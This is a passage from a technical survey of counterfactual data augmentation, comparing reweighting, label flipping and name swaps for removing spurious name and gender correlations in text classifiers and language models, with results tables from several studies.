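There is a much simpler way to balance the names, which is to leave the texts alone and count some of them more than others. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by

$$\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(S=s)}{P(Y=y,\,S=s)}$$

Each of A's 90 positive reviews gets a weight of about 0.56 and each of the 10 negative ones a weight of 5, so each group counts as 50 reviews. This weighting requires no edits to the reviews and, with unlimited data, leads to the same classifier as perfect swapping.

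With limited data, the drawback of reweighting is that half of the evidence about A comes from ten reviews. If two of them mention bad popcorn, those two count as much as ten reviews. By the usual formula for effective sample size, A's 100 weighted reviews are worth about 36 equally weighted ones. Swapping also draws on the other 990 negative reviews, because A's name can be put into any of them.

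Feder and colleagues express the difference as upper limits on how far the error on balanced data can exceed the error measured in training. Leaving out smaller terms, the excess is at most

$$\text{reweighting: }\sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\qquad\qquad\text{augmentation: }\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}D_c$$

Each limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $d$ measures how strongly the label and the attribute depend on each other. It is 1 when they are independent and grows with the correlation. $D_c$ is the distance between the edited texts and the texts that would have occurred with attribute $c$.

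A stronger correlation therefore worsens the upper limit for reweighting but not the one for augmentation. Augmentation has a different weakness, which is that the $D_c$ terms don't shrink as the dataset grows, so adding more reviews won't make up for bad edits. $N$ counts only the original texts, so ten renamed copies of a review don't amount to ten reviews. The copies add information about what a name can and cannot change, and the quality of that information depends on how well the program edits. Comparing the upper limits suggests which method needs less data, but it doesn't establish this for a particular dataset.

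An experiment on restaurant reviews supports the same conclusion. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that mentions of food correlated with the rating. They had GPT-4 rewrite reviews as if the reviewer had been more or less inclined to mention the food, using reviews with similar ratings as a guide. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts.

| Training method | Accuracy when the correlation changed |
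|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.68 |
| Guided rewrites added | 0.75 |
| Rewrites in the style of a randomly chosen review added | 0.62 |

The last row is a control. Adding machine-written text slightly hurt performance when the rewriting didn't target the spurious feature.

The researchers also damaged their edits on purpose, in synthetic data where the correct edit was known. Accuracy fell as the edits got worse, especially when the correlation was strong, but reweighting did better only when the damage was severe. Replacing one actor's name with another's is a much smaller edit than rewriting a review, so $D_c$ should usually be small for names.

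### Balancing by flipping the label

Label-flipping edits balance names too, because the words that a worker leaves unchanged end up equally often under both labels. Flipping all of A's reviews would give A 100 reviews under each label. Label flips also balance unchanged features that nobody suspected, such as the dinosaurs, which a name swap would miss because it neutralises only what the editor changes.

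This can go wrong when the worker leaves some genuine evidence unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference. A lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. To turn a true statement about the scene into a false one, a worker changes "eating" to "drinking". A model can learn from such pairs to look only at the verb and then miss the error in "the three children". The word "two" was also genuine evidence, but it appeared unchanged under both labels.

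They analyse the problem in a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has genuine features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$, drawn from normal distributions centred on $y\mu_r$ and $y\mu_s$:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\,I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\,I)$$

Suppose $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, so that the genuine and spurious features predict the label equally well in training. Least-squares regression gives them equal weights, $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$, whereas the robust solution is $\mu_r/2$ for the genuine features and zero for the spurious ones. A complete label flip shifts each example's genuine features by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class. Regression on the combined original and flipped data gives the robust solution.

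Now suppose the worker edits only some of the genuine features, and these account for a fraction $a$ of the squared length of $\mu_r$. The other genuine features become uncorrelated with the label, so regression drops them along with the spurious features. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the robust solution, on test data where the spurious features are independent of the label. The error is $1/6$ without augmentation, and they conclude that editing only some of the genuine features makes it larger if $a$ is below about 0.77.

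That threshold is too high. The proof treats the edited and unedited genuine features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. With their correlation included, the error after incomplete flips is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{a}{1+a},$$

which exceeds $1/6$ when $a$ is below $1/2$. The qualitative conclusion stands: in this model, flips that cover less than half of the genuine signal are worse than no flips at all.

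Fixed-label swaps avoid this problem. In the same model, replacing every $x_s$ with a random draw that ignores the label gives exactly the robust solution, however many genuine features there are, because the swap leaves those features unchanged. Keeping each original alongside one swapped copy only lowers the spurious weight from $1/3$ to $2/15$, much as A's odds fell to 1.7 to 1 when the originals stayed in.

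Joshi and He then looked for the same failure in RoBERTa. They grouped label-flipping human edits by type, trained on one type at a time with 1,400 examples, and tested on several types. The table gives percentage accuracy on inference pairs.

| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
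| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind and reduced it on the other kinds shown. The negation test has only 80 examples and the results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little. Quantity also seems to matter. When edits made up 10% of a larger set of 7,000 examples, training on insertions no longer reduced performance on negations, and both models scored 77.3%.

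In inference data, words such as "not" tend to occur with contradiction, and the workers' edits also strengthened this correlation. On pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on flipped ones. Replacement names can create new correlations in the same way, so a program that picks them must not favour some names for positive texts and others for negative ones.

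### When the editor has to guess

All of these calculations assume that the editor can tell which value of the attribute a text has. When the attribute is an actor's name, the editor can usually read it in the text. Mouli and colleagues examine what happens when the text is ambiguous and the editor picks the most likely value.

In their example, the task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, and the spurious attribute is whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The tenth is sarcastic and writes in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like. An editor who sees a positive review reasonably assumes that the reviewer is straightforward and liked the product, so the editor writes a negative review as the counterfactual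 copy.

But the review might have come from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. Training pushes the classifier towards equal outputs for positive and negative tones, but it does not constrain the output for neutral ones because the editor never writes the neutral version.

Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing in this way never imposes a stronger invariance than intended, but can impose a strictly weaker one. Their proof uses a small numerical example. Let $X=Z+2U$, where $Z$ is the spurious attribute, which is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $U$ is background variation, which is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. $X$ can therefore be $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$.

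An observed $X=1$ can come from $Z=-1$ and $U=1$, or from $Z=1$ and $U=0$. The first explanation is twice as likely. An editor who assumes it and changes $Z$ to $1$ gets $X=3$, so the classifier is trained to give 1 and 3 the same output. By the same reasoning, it is trained to give $-1$ and $-3$ the same output. Only the less likely explanation, $U=0$, connects 1 with $-1$, so an editor would have to consider both explanations to link all four values. If the editor assumes the likelier one each time, the classifier can still give 1 and 3 a different output from $-1$ and $-3$.

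For names, the nearest equivalent is ambiguity. In "Paris was the worst thing about the film", the reviewer may have meant Paris Hilton, but a program that always labels "Paris" as a city will replace it only with other cities, such as Lyon and Rome. The copies then link the text to those cities and leave the model's treatment of actresses unchanged.

Mouli and colleagues prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it affects trained classifiers. It should matter less when replacing full names, which a program can identify directly from the text, than when rewriting tone or style, where the attribute is hidden. They propose either sampling an interpretation according to its probability or writing a copy for each likely interpretation. For example, "Paris" would be replaced with a city in some copies and an actress in others.

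## Choosing which names to replace and what to put in their place

To swap names in a training set, an editor, usually a program, has to find the names, decide which to change, draw replacements, update every mention, decide how many copies to make, and discard bad copies. A mistake at any step can leave the old correlation in place or create a new one.

### Finding the names

Programs usually find names with a named entity tagger, a model that labels each name in a text with its type, such as person or place. Looking names up in a list is simpler, but many names are also ordinary words. *It's All in the Name* therefore combined a list of first names with a tagger, to distinguish names such as Rose and Mark from the ordinary words "rose" and "mark". Qian and colleagues also combined a tagger with a list, which contained 785 demographic terms, including names.

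The combination still sometimes fails. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied the swap from *It's All in the Name* to short biographies. In one, it changed "he" to "she" but kept the name "Mark". In another, about a woman called Memory, it kept her name but changed her Bachelor and Masters degrees to "Spinster and Mistresses".

Occasional random misses by the tagger do little harm to the balance of names. In the earlier example, actor A appeared in 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and randomly renaming every review brought this to about 100 of each. If the tagger misses one name in five at random, A ends up in about 98 positive and 82 negative reviews, which is still close to even. But taggers' mistakes are rarely random. A tagger may always miss a name that looks like an ordinary word, which leaves that name in all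 its original reviews.

### Deciding which names to change

An editor can replace every name that doesn't affect the label, or only the names that the model relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava test for reliance before they generate any edits. Applied to names, their test would use reviews whose label is the opposite of the one the name usually appears with. For example, if Morgan Freeman appears mostly in positive reviews, the test would measure how often the model classifies negative reviews that name him as positive, and whether that rate is significantly higher than for comparable reviews that don't mention him.

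Replacing only the names that a significance test flags saves work but can miss rare names. Suppose name A appears in ten negative reviews, and a model misjudges two of them, compared with one in ten negative reviews without A. The error rate is twice as high for A, but the test statistic is only about 1.0, below the usual threshold of 1.64. Replacing every name of a given type avoids this problem and covers shortcuts that nobody suspected, but it requires more edits, and any of them can go wrong.

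Some texts are better left unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, excluded pregnancy and prostate complaints from its gender swaps because the results would be clinically implausible. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used keywords and years to skip sentences about politics and history, where swaps easily produce false statements. But a politician who appears only in skipped sentences stays as strongly linked to the label as before.

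It's also sensible to edit texts with each label equally often, as Matton and colleagues did with their biographies of attorneys and paralegals. If most of the edited texts had one label, a model could learn to predict that label from traces of the editing, such as smoother grammar.

### Pairing names by frequency and gender

The most detailed early work on choosing replacement names dealt with gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* had swapped 124 pairs of gendered words. The paper's refined version of this method left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth".

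Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed in *It's All in the Name* that this rule can leave a text unchanged. If a text introduces Tom and then says "He is a successful and powerful executive", the rule keeps "he" because it refers to Tom, so the copy is identical to the original. Including the copy in the training data adds a second example of "he" beside "executive".

Their solution was to swap the names too, in fixed pairs. They took the 2,500 most common male and 2,500 most common female first names from US Social Security records. Each name becomes a point with two coordinates, the number of people of its more common gender who have had it and the number of people of the other gender. The pairing minimises the total distance between partners:

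$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{2500}\big\lVert m_i-f_{\pi(i)}\big\rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the point for male name $i$, and $f_{\pi(i)}$ is the point for the female name paired with it. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best pairing.

Names need to be matched on both their frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, so a text about a male Taylor would become a text about John, with no change of gender. Matching on gender association alone could pair the very common James with the rare Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in contexts written about men and become a new sign of them.

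Suppose James is at (100, 1), Jordan at (40, 15), Mary at (95, 1) and Taylor at (45, 12), where the coordinates are invented counts in thousands. Pairing James with Mary and Jordan with Taylor gives a total distance of about 11, while pairing James with Taylor and Jordan with Mary gives about 113.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also preferred substitution to augmentation, because duplicating a corpus gives it unnatural statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times. They chose each document for editing with probability one half, and edited the whole document so that it stayed consistent.

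They trained embeddings on a large collection of news articles and on Wikipedia. One test measures how much more closely mathematics or science words are associated with male words than arts words are. The table gives the effect size, where zero means no difference.

| Training text | News, maths | News, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
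| Copies with gendered words swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| The same, except words referring to named people | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Copies with gendered words and names swapped | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Half the documents replaced, with gendered words and names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On news text, the swap lost most of its benefit when it left words that referred to named people unchanged. The bias stayed near its original level, so there is little sign that the duplicated sentences made it worse. On Wikipedia, only the versions that swapped names had much effect, mainly on the mathematics test.

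The researchers also tested whether stereotyped words still clustered by gender. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the unedited embeddings, clustered them, and scored how closely the clusters matched gender. With half the documents replaced and names swapped, the score fell by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. A rival method, which removes a gender direction from finished embeddings, reduced the score by 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia when given the same 5,000 names, so the longer word list alone doesn't explain the improvement.

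Much of the gender information remained, since a classifier trained on some of the stereotyped words from Wikipedia could still identify the original gender association of 88.9% of the others. The embeddings lost little general quality. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on news text and from 0.368 to 0.362 on Wikipedia. The results for sentiment classification were inconclusive.

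These embeddings give every word one fixed representation, so the figures are weak evidence about current language models. The pairing method is still usable, but it covers only US first names and two genders, and has no nicknames. Fixed pairs balance gender but not necessarily labels, as the swap between actors A and B showed.

### Where the new name comes from

The replacement pool is the set of names the program draws from. If these names come from the training set, the edited texts are fairly realistic, and a suspicious name can land in texts with the opposite label, which breaks its correlation. The program has to ignore the label when it draws a name. Drawing names in proportion to their frequency keeps rare names rare, whereas giving every distinct name the same chance makes rare names more common.

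Rare names are hard to balance across labels. If two labels are equally common and a name appears in two texts, both texts will have the same label half the time. With five texts, the chance that all of them share a label is about 6%. A small pool of replacement names puts each name in more texts, so it balances more reliably but gives the model less variety. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), a test of nationality bias in language models, used only ten names for each combination of nationality and gender.

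A large lexicon offers much more variety. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of programs for altering text, includes one that finds Chinese names with a tagger and replaces them with names from a large corpus. But a lexicon may almost never produce the name that caused the problem. In that case, actor A's counts don't change if the original examples stay in the training set. Dropping the originals removes A from the data, along with any evidence that could correct what the model learned about A in pretraining.

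Lexicons contain few names from some origins. *NameBERT* (2026), which predicts nationality from names, filled such gaps by asking GPT-5 for up to 5,000 realistic names for each underrepresented country. The prompt discouraged using any first or last name more than three times. This adds variety, but real names repeat far more often, so making the pool realistic would require weighting the names afterwards.

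Text stays more coherent when the new name matches the old one in gender and origin. Matching gender avoids having to change pronouns, and matching origin makes the name less likely to clash with the rest of the story. *EQUITRIAGE* drew names from pools matched on gender and race and grouped by surname frequency in the US Census. For example, it replaced Keisha with Aaliyah.

Any attribute the new name shares with the old one stays correlated with the label. If films starring women get worse reviews in the training data, replacing actresses only with other actresses preserves that correlation. Names are also uncertain evidence of group membership. Görge and colleagues left names out of their word lists because someone named Jordan can be a man or a woman, and someone named Markus may not be Christian.

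Invented strings such as "Velka Dromm" have no reputation and probably few associations from pretraining, although their spelling may suggest a gender or a language. When the originals stay in the training data, invented names have the same weakness as names from the lexicon. A model might also learn to ignore strange names but keep relying on familiar ones.

Entity masking replaces a name with a placeholder such as PERSON. Tokpo and Calders object that real texts contain real names, so the correlations can return when people use the model. Masking names in those texts too would address this, but then a tagger error could affect any prediction. A placeholder also may not be neutral. Matton and colleagues made gender-neutral biographies by reducing first names to an initial and using "they", but their default was to average predictions over several versions because a truly neutral value may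 not exist.

| Pool | Realism | Correlation that remains | Rare names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set names | High | Little, if draws ignore the label and copies are numerous | Depend on how the program weights the draw |
| Large lexicon | Fairly high | Old names keep theirs if the originals stay | Many appear, each only a few times |
| Matched names | Highest | Anything the match preserves, such as gender | Stay rare if matched on frequency |
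| Invented strings | Low | Old names keep theirs if the originals stay | Real ones get no extra coverage |
| Placeholders | Lowest | Associations from pretraining | Disappear from masked texts |

For a known shortcut, names from the training set seem to be the best default replacements. Adding some lexicon names makes sense if the model's inputs will mention many people who don't appear in the training data.

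### Changing every mention

A program that replaces each spelling of a name separately can split one person into two. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) gives the example of a beauty queen whose biography calls her both Christina and Kristina. A dictionary swap changed the two spellings to Joe and Gilbert. Drawing one replacement name per person prevents this, but the program first has to work out which mentions refer to the same person.

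Pronouns cause similar problems. The word list from *It's All in the Name* lacked "herself", so when Anthony replaced Laura in a biography, the text said he discovered programming after teaching "herself" some Python. The editing rules of Matton and colleagues cover pronouns, gendered nouns, titles such as "Mr", and names inside e-mail addresses.

Other languages need more changes than English. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) includes job-seeker profiles in several languages. Changing the person's gender often left English profiles almost untouched, but French, Spanish and German ones needed extensive rewriting because job titles and other words agree with the person's gender. Unwanted changes were fairly rare, but people still had to check the results.

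### How many copies to make

Software often offers both augmentation and substitution. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for reducing bias, calls them two-sided and one-sided augmentation. Qian and colleagues replaced each text with one edited version, chosen at random from the possible edits. This kept the dataset the same size, so extra data couldn't explain any improvement.

Substituting names in only half the texts would leave the same imbalance as keeping every original and adding one substituted copy of each. With random draws from ten actors, A would end up in about 95 positive and 55 negative reviews, and the odds would be 1.7 to 1 under either method. Editing half the documents works better for a two-way gender swap, because each edit moves a text to the other gender, leaving the two genders equally common under each label.

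When a program drops all the originals, every editing error replaces a good text with a flawed one. If the edits are unreliable, it seems safer to keep the originals and add several edited copies of each.

### Filtering out bad copies

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SSDAU*, measured the effect of a filter on joint entity and relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence and returns triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Mitch Mustain, "place lived", Arkansas).

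One program splits labelled sentences into the two entities and the relation, then groups pieces of the same kind so that each can be replaced only by another of its kind. It scores each candidate replacement's similarity to the original piece from 0 to 1 and discards candidates below 0.7. On one version of a dataset of *New York Times* sentences, this left 9,779 of the 50,492 candidates that scored at least 0.5. The program adds the altered copies to the original sentences and keeps their labels. A further filter removes copies that no longer fit the original relation or topic.

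The table gives precision, the percentage of extracted triples that are correct, on partially annotated versions of two datasets.

| Training data | New York Times | WebNLG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.17 | 90.62 | 90.39 |
| With filtered copies | 92.00 | 92.80 | 92.40 |
| With unfiltered copies | 89.92 | 90.84 | 90.38 |

Without the final filter, the two-point gain disappeared. The average score differed from that without augmentation by only 0.01 points, and precision on WebNLG rose slightly, although He and colleagues describe the unfiltered result as worse than no augmentation. They label the extraction model CasRel, but the figures match those they report elsewhere for another model, OneRel.

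More worryingly, precision fell to 69.02 when the program changed both entities but not the relation, which is the closest case to ordinary entity replacement. The paper attributes this to such edits only partly enforcing the semantic constraints. Implausible names alone would hardly cause a 21-point fall, so it seems more likely that many copies had wrong labels.

The full method raised average F1, which combines precision with the share of true triples found, from 90.67 to 91.95. The gain was larger with a tenth of the training data, from 75.83 to 79.75. Training with examples generated by a language model gave 87.89, but He and colleagues present this as a reference point, not a test of the best current models.

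The filter still accepts some strange sentences. In one, Amy Grant replaces Mitch Mustain as the freshman who led the Arkansas Razorbacks to victory over Alabama. A model can learn to extract the relation from that sentence, but anyone building a database of facts would want to exclude it.

*SSDAU* was designed to improve accuracy, and its similarity threshold may even preserve shortcuts, because new names that closely resemble the old ones may share the features the model uses to predict the label.

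A strict filter can also reject too many edits for the augmentation to achieve its purpose. Görge and colleagues, who replaced demographic words rather than names, compared a simple word-list swap with a cautious version in which a language model usually chose the new word and then checked the sentence. One person judged 100 sentences for each method and attribute, counting a decision as correct if the program made a good edit or rightly left the sentence unchanged. Imbalance measures how unevenly the groups appear in the data.

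| Attribute | Method | Correct decisions | Sentences changed | Reduction in imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Word list | 40% | 190,000 | 44% |
| Gender | Cautious | 77% | 80,000 | 63% |
| Age | Word list | 23% | 18,000 | 85% |
| Age | Cautious | 78% | 1,300 | 6% |
| Religion | Word list | 6% | 6,100 | 47% |
| Religion | Cautious | 46% | 1,200 | 7% |

For gender, the cautious method made better decisions and left the data more balanced, partly because it based the number of sentences to change on the size of the imbalance. For age and religion, it also made better decisions but left the data almost as unbalanced as before, so an editor should check the name counts again after filtering. In named entity recognition, a model trained on the original data can also act as the filter.

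### Word lists or language models

Word lists require few resources and are consistent, and their mistakes are easy to search for. Language models handle context better but can change words that should stay the same. Tokpo and Calders trained a rewriting model on corrected output from a word list and compared the two methods. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns higher probabilities to the words in a text.

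| Online comments | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 100.8 |
| Word-list swap | 109.5 |
| Rewriting model | 92.8 |

The rewritten comments were more predictable than the originals, which suggests that the rewriting model had tidied up people's writing as well as changing the gender. It also introduced errors, such as changing "Bachelor of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing" in one biography. The model changed the gender in 76.3% of comments, compared with 75.7% for the word list.

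General chatbots had other weaknesses in 2024. According to Tokpo and Calders, ChatGPT wrote good counterfactuals but cost more and sometimes skipped names, especially those of public figures. This is serious when the aim is to remove shortcuts, because famous names probably have the strongest associations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 changed the name of the beauty contest "Miss Earth" to "Mister Hero".

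Clearer instructions and automatic checks can limit such mistakes. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus edit biographies under rules that told it to change nothing else, even awkward phrasing, and let it declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite, and Opus had one chance to correct any that failed. Each rewrite then went through five automatic checks, including one for leftover signs of the old gender and one that its word count was 0.75 to 1.3 times the original's. Each edit takes two to four calls to a large model, which is affordable for a few thousand biographies but expensive for millions of texts.

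It probably works best to have a language model group the mentions of each entity and correct the pronouns, while ordinary code draws the new name. A language model that picks the names may use the same few repeatedly, or use different names in positive and negative texts. Görge and colleagues drew 20% of their replacement words at random to preserve variety.

### The whole procedure

For fixed-label swaps, the steps fit into a short program:

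```
for each training text x with label y:
    find the names in x and group all mentions of each entity
    targets = entities whose names do not affect y
    if there are no targets: keep x and go to the next text
    repeat k times:
        e = a random entity from targets
        n = a random name of the same type, drawn without using y
        x2 = x with every mention of e changed to fit n
        if x2 passes the checks: save (x2, y)
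    augmentation: keep x as well
    substitution: drop x if at least one copy passed
count each name under each label; draw again if the counts are uneven
```

The table follows an invented sentence from a positive review through one pass.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | "Mark Rivers directs his first thriller, and Rivers never lets it drag." |
| Group the mentions | "Mark Rivers", "his" and "Rivers" refer to one person |
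| Check the label | "Never lets it drag" is praise whoever the director is |
| Draw a name | Ingrid Solheim |
| Change every mention | "Ingrid Solheim directs her first thriller, and Solheim never lets it drag." |
| Check the copy | The old name is gone, the pronoun fits and nothing else has changed |
| Save | The new sentence, labelled positive |

If the tagger mistook the second "Rivers" for a place, the copy would read "Ingrid Solheim directs her first thriller, and Rivers never lets it drag." Unless the checks caught the mistake, the training data would gain another positive example containing "Rivers."

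## Text classification and fairness, where the name is background

Entity replacement is easiest to justify when the answer doesn't depend on who is named, as in judging a review's sentiment, the occupation in a biography or the toxicity of most comments. The same is true of some coreference problems, in which a model works out which words refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", "he" refers to the doctor, and "she" would too. Most studies of these tasks come from fairness research and usually swap gendered words or other markers of a group rather than individual names, so their results are only indirect evidence about names.

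### Doctors, nurses and pronouns

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, the 2018 paper that named counterfactual data augmentation, defines it for any edit $c$. If $D$ is a set of texts $x$ with labels $y$, the model trains on

$$D\cup\{(c(x),y):(x,y)\in D\}$$

Each edited copy keeps the original's label by definition. The paper's naive edit swaps every gendered word on its list. The grammar-aware edit refines this by leaving words that refer to a named person unchanged and using part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

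To measure bias, the paper put occupations into 20 sentence templates like the one about the doctor. A coreference model gives each pair of expressions a score, which is higher if they seem to refer to the same person. The aggregate occupation bias (AOB) compares the scores for "he" and "she":

$$\text{AOB}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(s(t,o,\text{he})-s(t,o,\text{she})\big)\right|$$

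Here $O$ is the set of occupations, $T$ the set of templates and $s$ the model's score for linking the occupation to the pronoun. The table gives the results for two coreference models, with F1 on the ordinary test documents.

| Model | Training data | F1 | AOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original | 67.20 | 3.00 |
| First | With grammar-aware copies | 67.40 | 1.03 |
| Second | Original | 69.10 | 2.95 |
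| Second | With grammar-aware copies | 69.02 | 0.93 |

Bias fell by about two thirds, and F1 hardly changed. For the second model, the paper also gives the average without the absolute value, which fell from 2.74 to 0.07. Swapping therefore almost eliminated the general preference for "he". The remaining bias of 0.93 consists of preferences that lean male for some occupations and female for others.

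Removing the gender direction from the second model's word embeddings after training reduced its bias to 0.90 but lowered F1 by three points. Combining this with swapped copies overcorrected and biased the model toward "she" for the occupations tested.

The paper also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and compared the two edits. Perplexity (lower is better) barely rose.

| Training data | Perplexity | AOB |
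|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.39 | 0.054 |
| With grammar-aware copies | 84.03 | 0.029 |
| With naive copies | 83.63 | 0.008 |

The naive edit reduced bias much more, partly because the bias test makes its sentence pairs with the same naive swap, so a model trained on both versions of many sentences should do well on it. The test's templates also contain no names, so they can't reveal the awkward "King Elizabeth" sentences that the grammar-aware edit avoids. These results are good evidence that swapping weakens the link between pronouns and occupations in short sentences, but they provide little evidence about longer texts that discuss named people.

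### The cost of further training

Later studies usually start from a pretrained model and train it further on swapped text, which can damage what the model has learned. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that plain swaps produce text unlike the pretraining data. Their method swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each sentence with more context.

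A filter then discards the 30% of sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model, the one being corrected. To score ambiguity, the program samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning and measures how uncertain the model is between the groups.

In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of test items for which a model prefers a stereotyped continuation to an anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no overall preference. The language score is the percentage for which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one.

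| Model | Further training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT | Swaps with added context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Swaps with added context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language score by more than 11 points and improved its stereotype score by only 1.4. Adding context recovered most of the loss, but the stereotype score still improved by only 2.2 points. After further training to identify occupations from biographies, models showed about as much gender bias with the new method as with plain swaps.

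On CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test, BERT scored 54.96 with plain swaps and 53.43 with added context. The test has 262 sentence pairs about gender, so the scores differ by only four pairs, too few to show that one method is better.

It's also unclear how much of the language loss comes from swapping. The bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the training text. Training that long on one kind of text could itself harm a model, and Parihar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model for as long on the unswapped commentary. They also had no comparison with rephrased but unswapped sentences, so better-written text may explain part of the recovery.

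A stereotype score near 50 can also mean that the model is damaged, since a model that chooses at random gets 50 too. One rival method in the comparison brought BERT's stereotype score to 49.16 but lowered its language score to 50.25, which means the model could hardly tell a meaningful continuation from a meaningless one.

### A gender gap based on three errors

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) reports that a word-for-word gender swap nearly closed a gap between groups but lowered accuracy. The classifier is a logistic regression on word frequencies that predicts whether a short sentence mentions cash. Karri and Mallireddy compared the swap with LGSA, in which GPT-4 writes two paraphrases of each sentence with the gender changed. Automatic checks then reject paraphrases that no longer fit the original label or fail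 to change the gender.

| Training data | Accuracy | Male sentences | Female sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With word swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With LGSA paraphrases | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but the smallest one that fits the first row has 69 male and 23 female sentences. The classifier would have made one error on the male sentences and two on the female ones. With one fewer error on the female sentences, the gap would have been 2.9 points instead of 7.2. Classifying 21 of 23 female sentences correctly is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

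The other rows can't come from the same 92 sentences, because no number of correct answers on them gives 96.3% or 98.1%. The program may have split each dataset into training and test sentences after adding the edited copies. If so, the classifiers were tested on different sentences, and some test sentences were near copies of training sentences. Either way, the table is too weak to show that swapping lowers accuracy or that paraphrasing restores it.

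The task is also unusual because searching for the word "cash" would solve it. A more direct test of reliance on gender would be to change only the gender in each test sentence and count how many predictions change.

The paper's examples are more useful than its figures. A word swap turns "He mans the grill" into "She mans the grill", while GPT-4 writes "She tends the grill". In a sentence where an obstetrician tells "her patient that she should avoid heavy lifting during the third trimester", the word swap turns the pregnant patient into a man. GPT-4 keeps the patient female and drops the obstetrician's pronoun. This is more natural, but the classifier no longer gets a sentence about a male obstetrician, so the edit would pass a fluency check without helping to balance the data by gender.

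### Editing several correlations at once

A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, and handling each with a separate swap would be slow. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to break several at once. A language model first splits a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object, such as (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). Several classifiers trained on the task then vote on which words matter. The program treats a word as evidence for the label if most classifiers rate it important, and as suspect if only a minority do.

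The language model rewrites the statements that contain evidence so that the label flips, and keeps the statements with suspect words. The program also swaps gendered words, reorders some of the other statements and occasionally drops one. The language model then turns the result back into prose.

If CoBA classes an actor's name as suspect, it therefore keeps the name in the text and pairs it with the opposite label, rather than swapping the name and keeping the label. This balances the name across labels, as do the reviews that crowd workers rewrote for Kaushik and colleagues.

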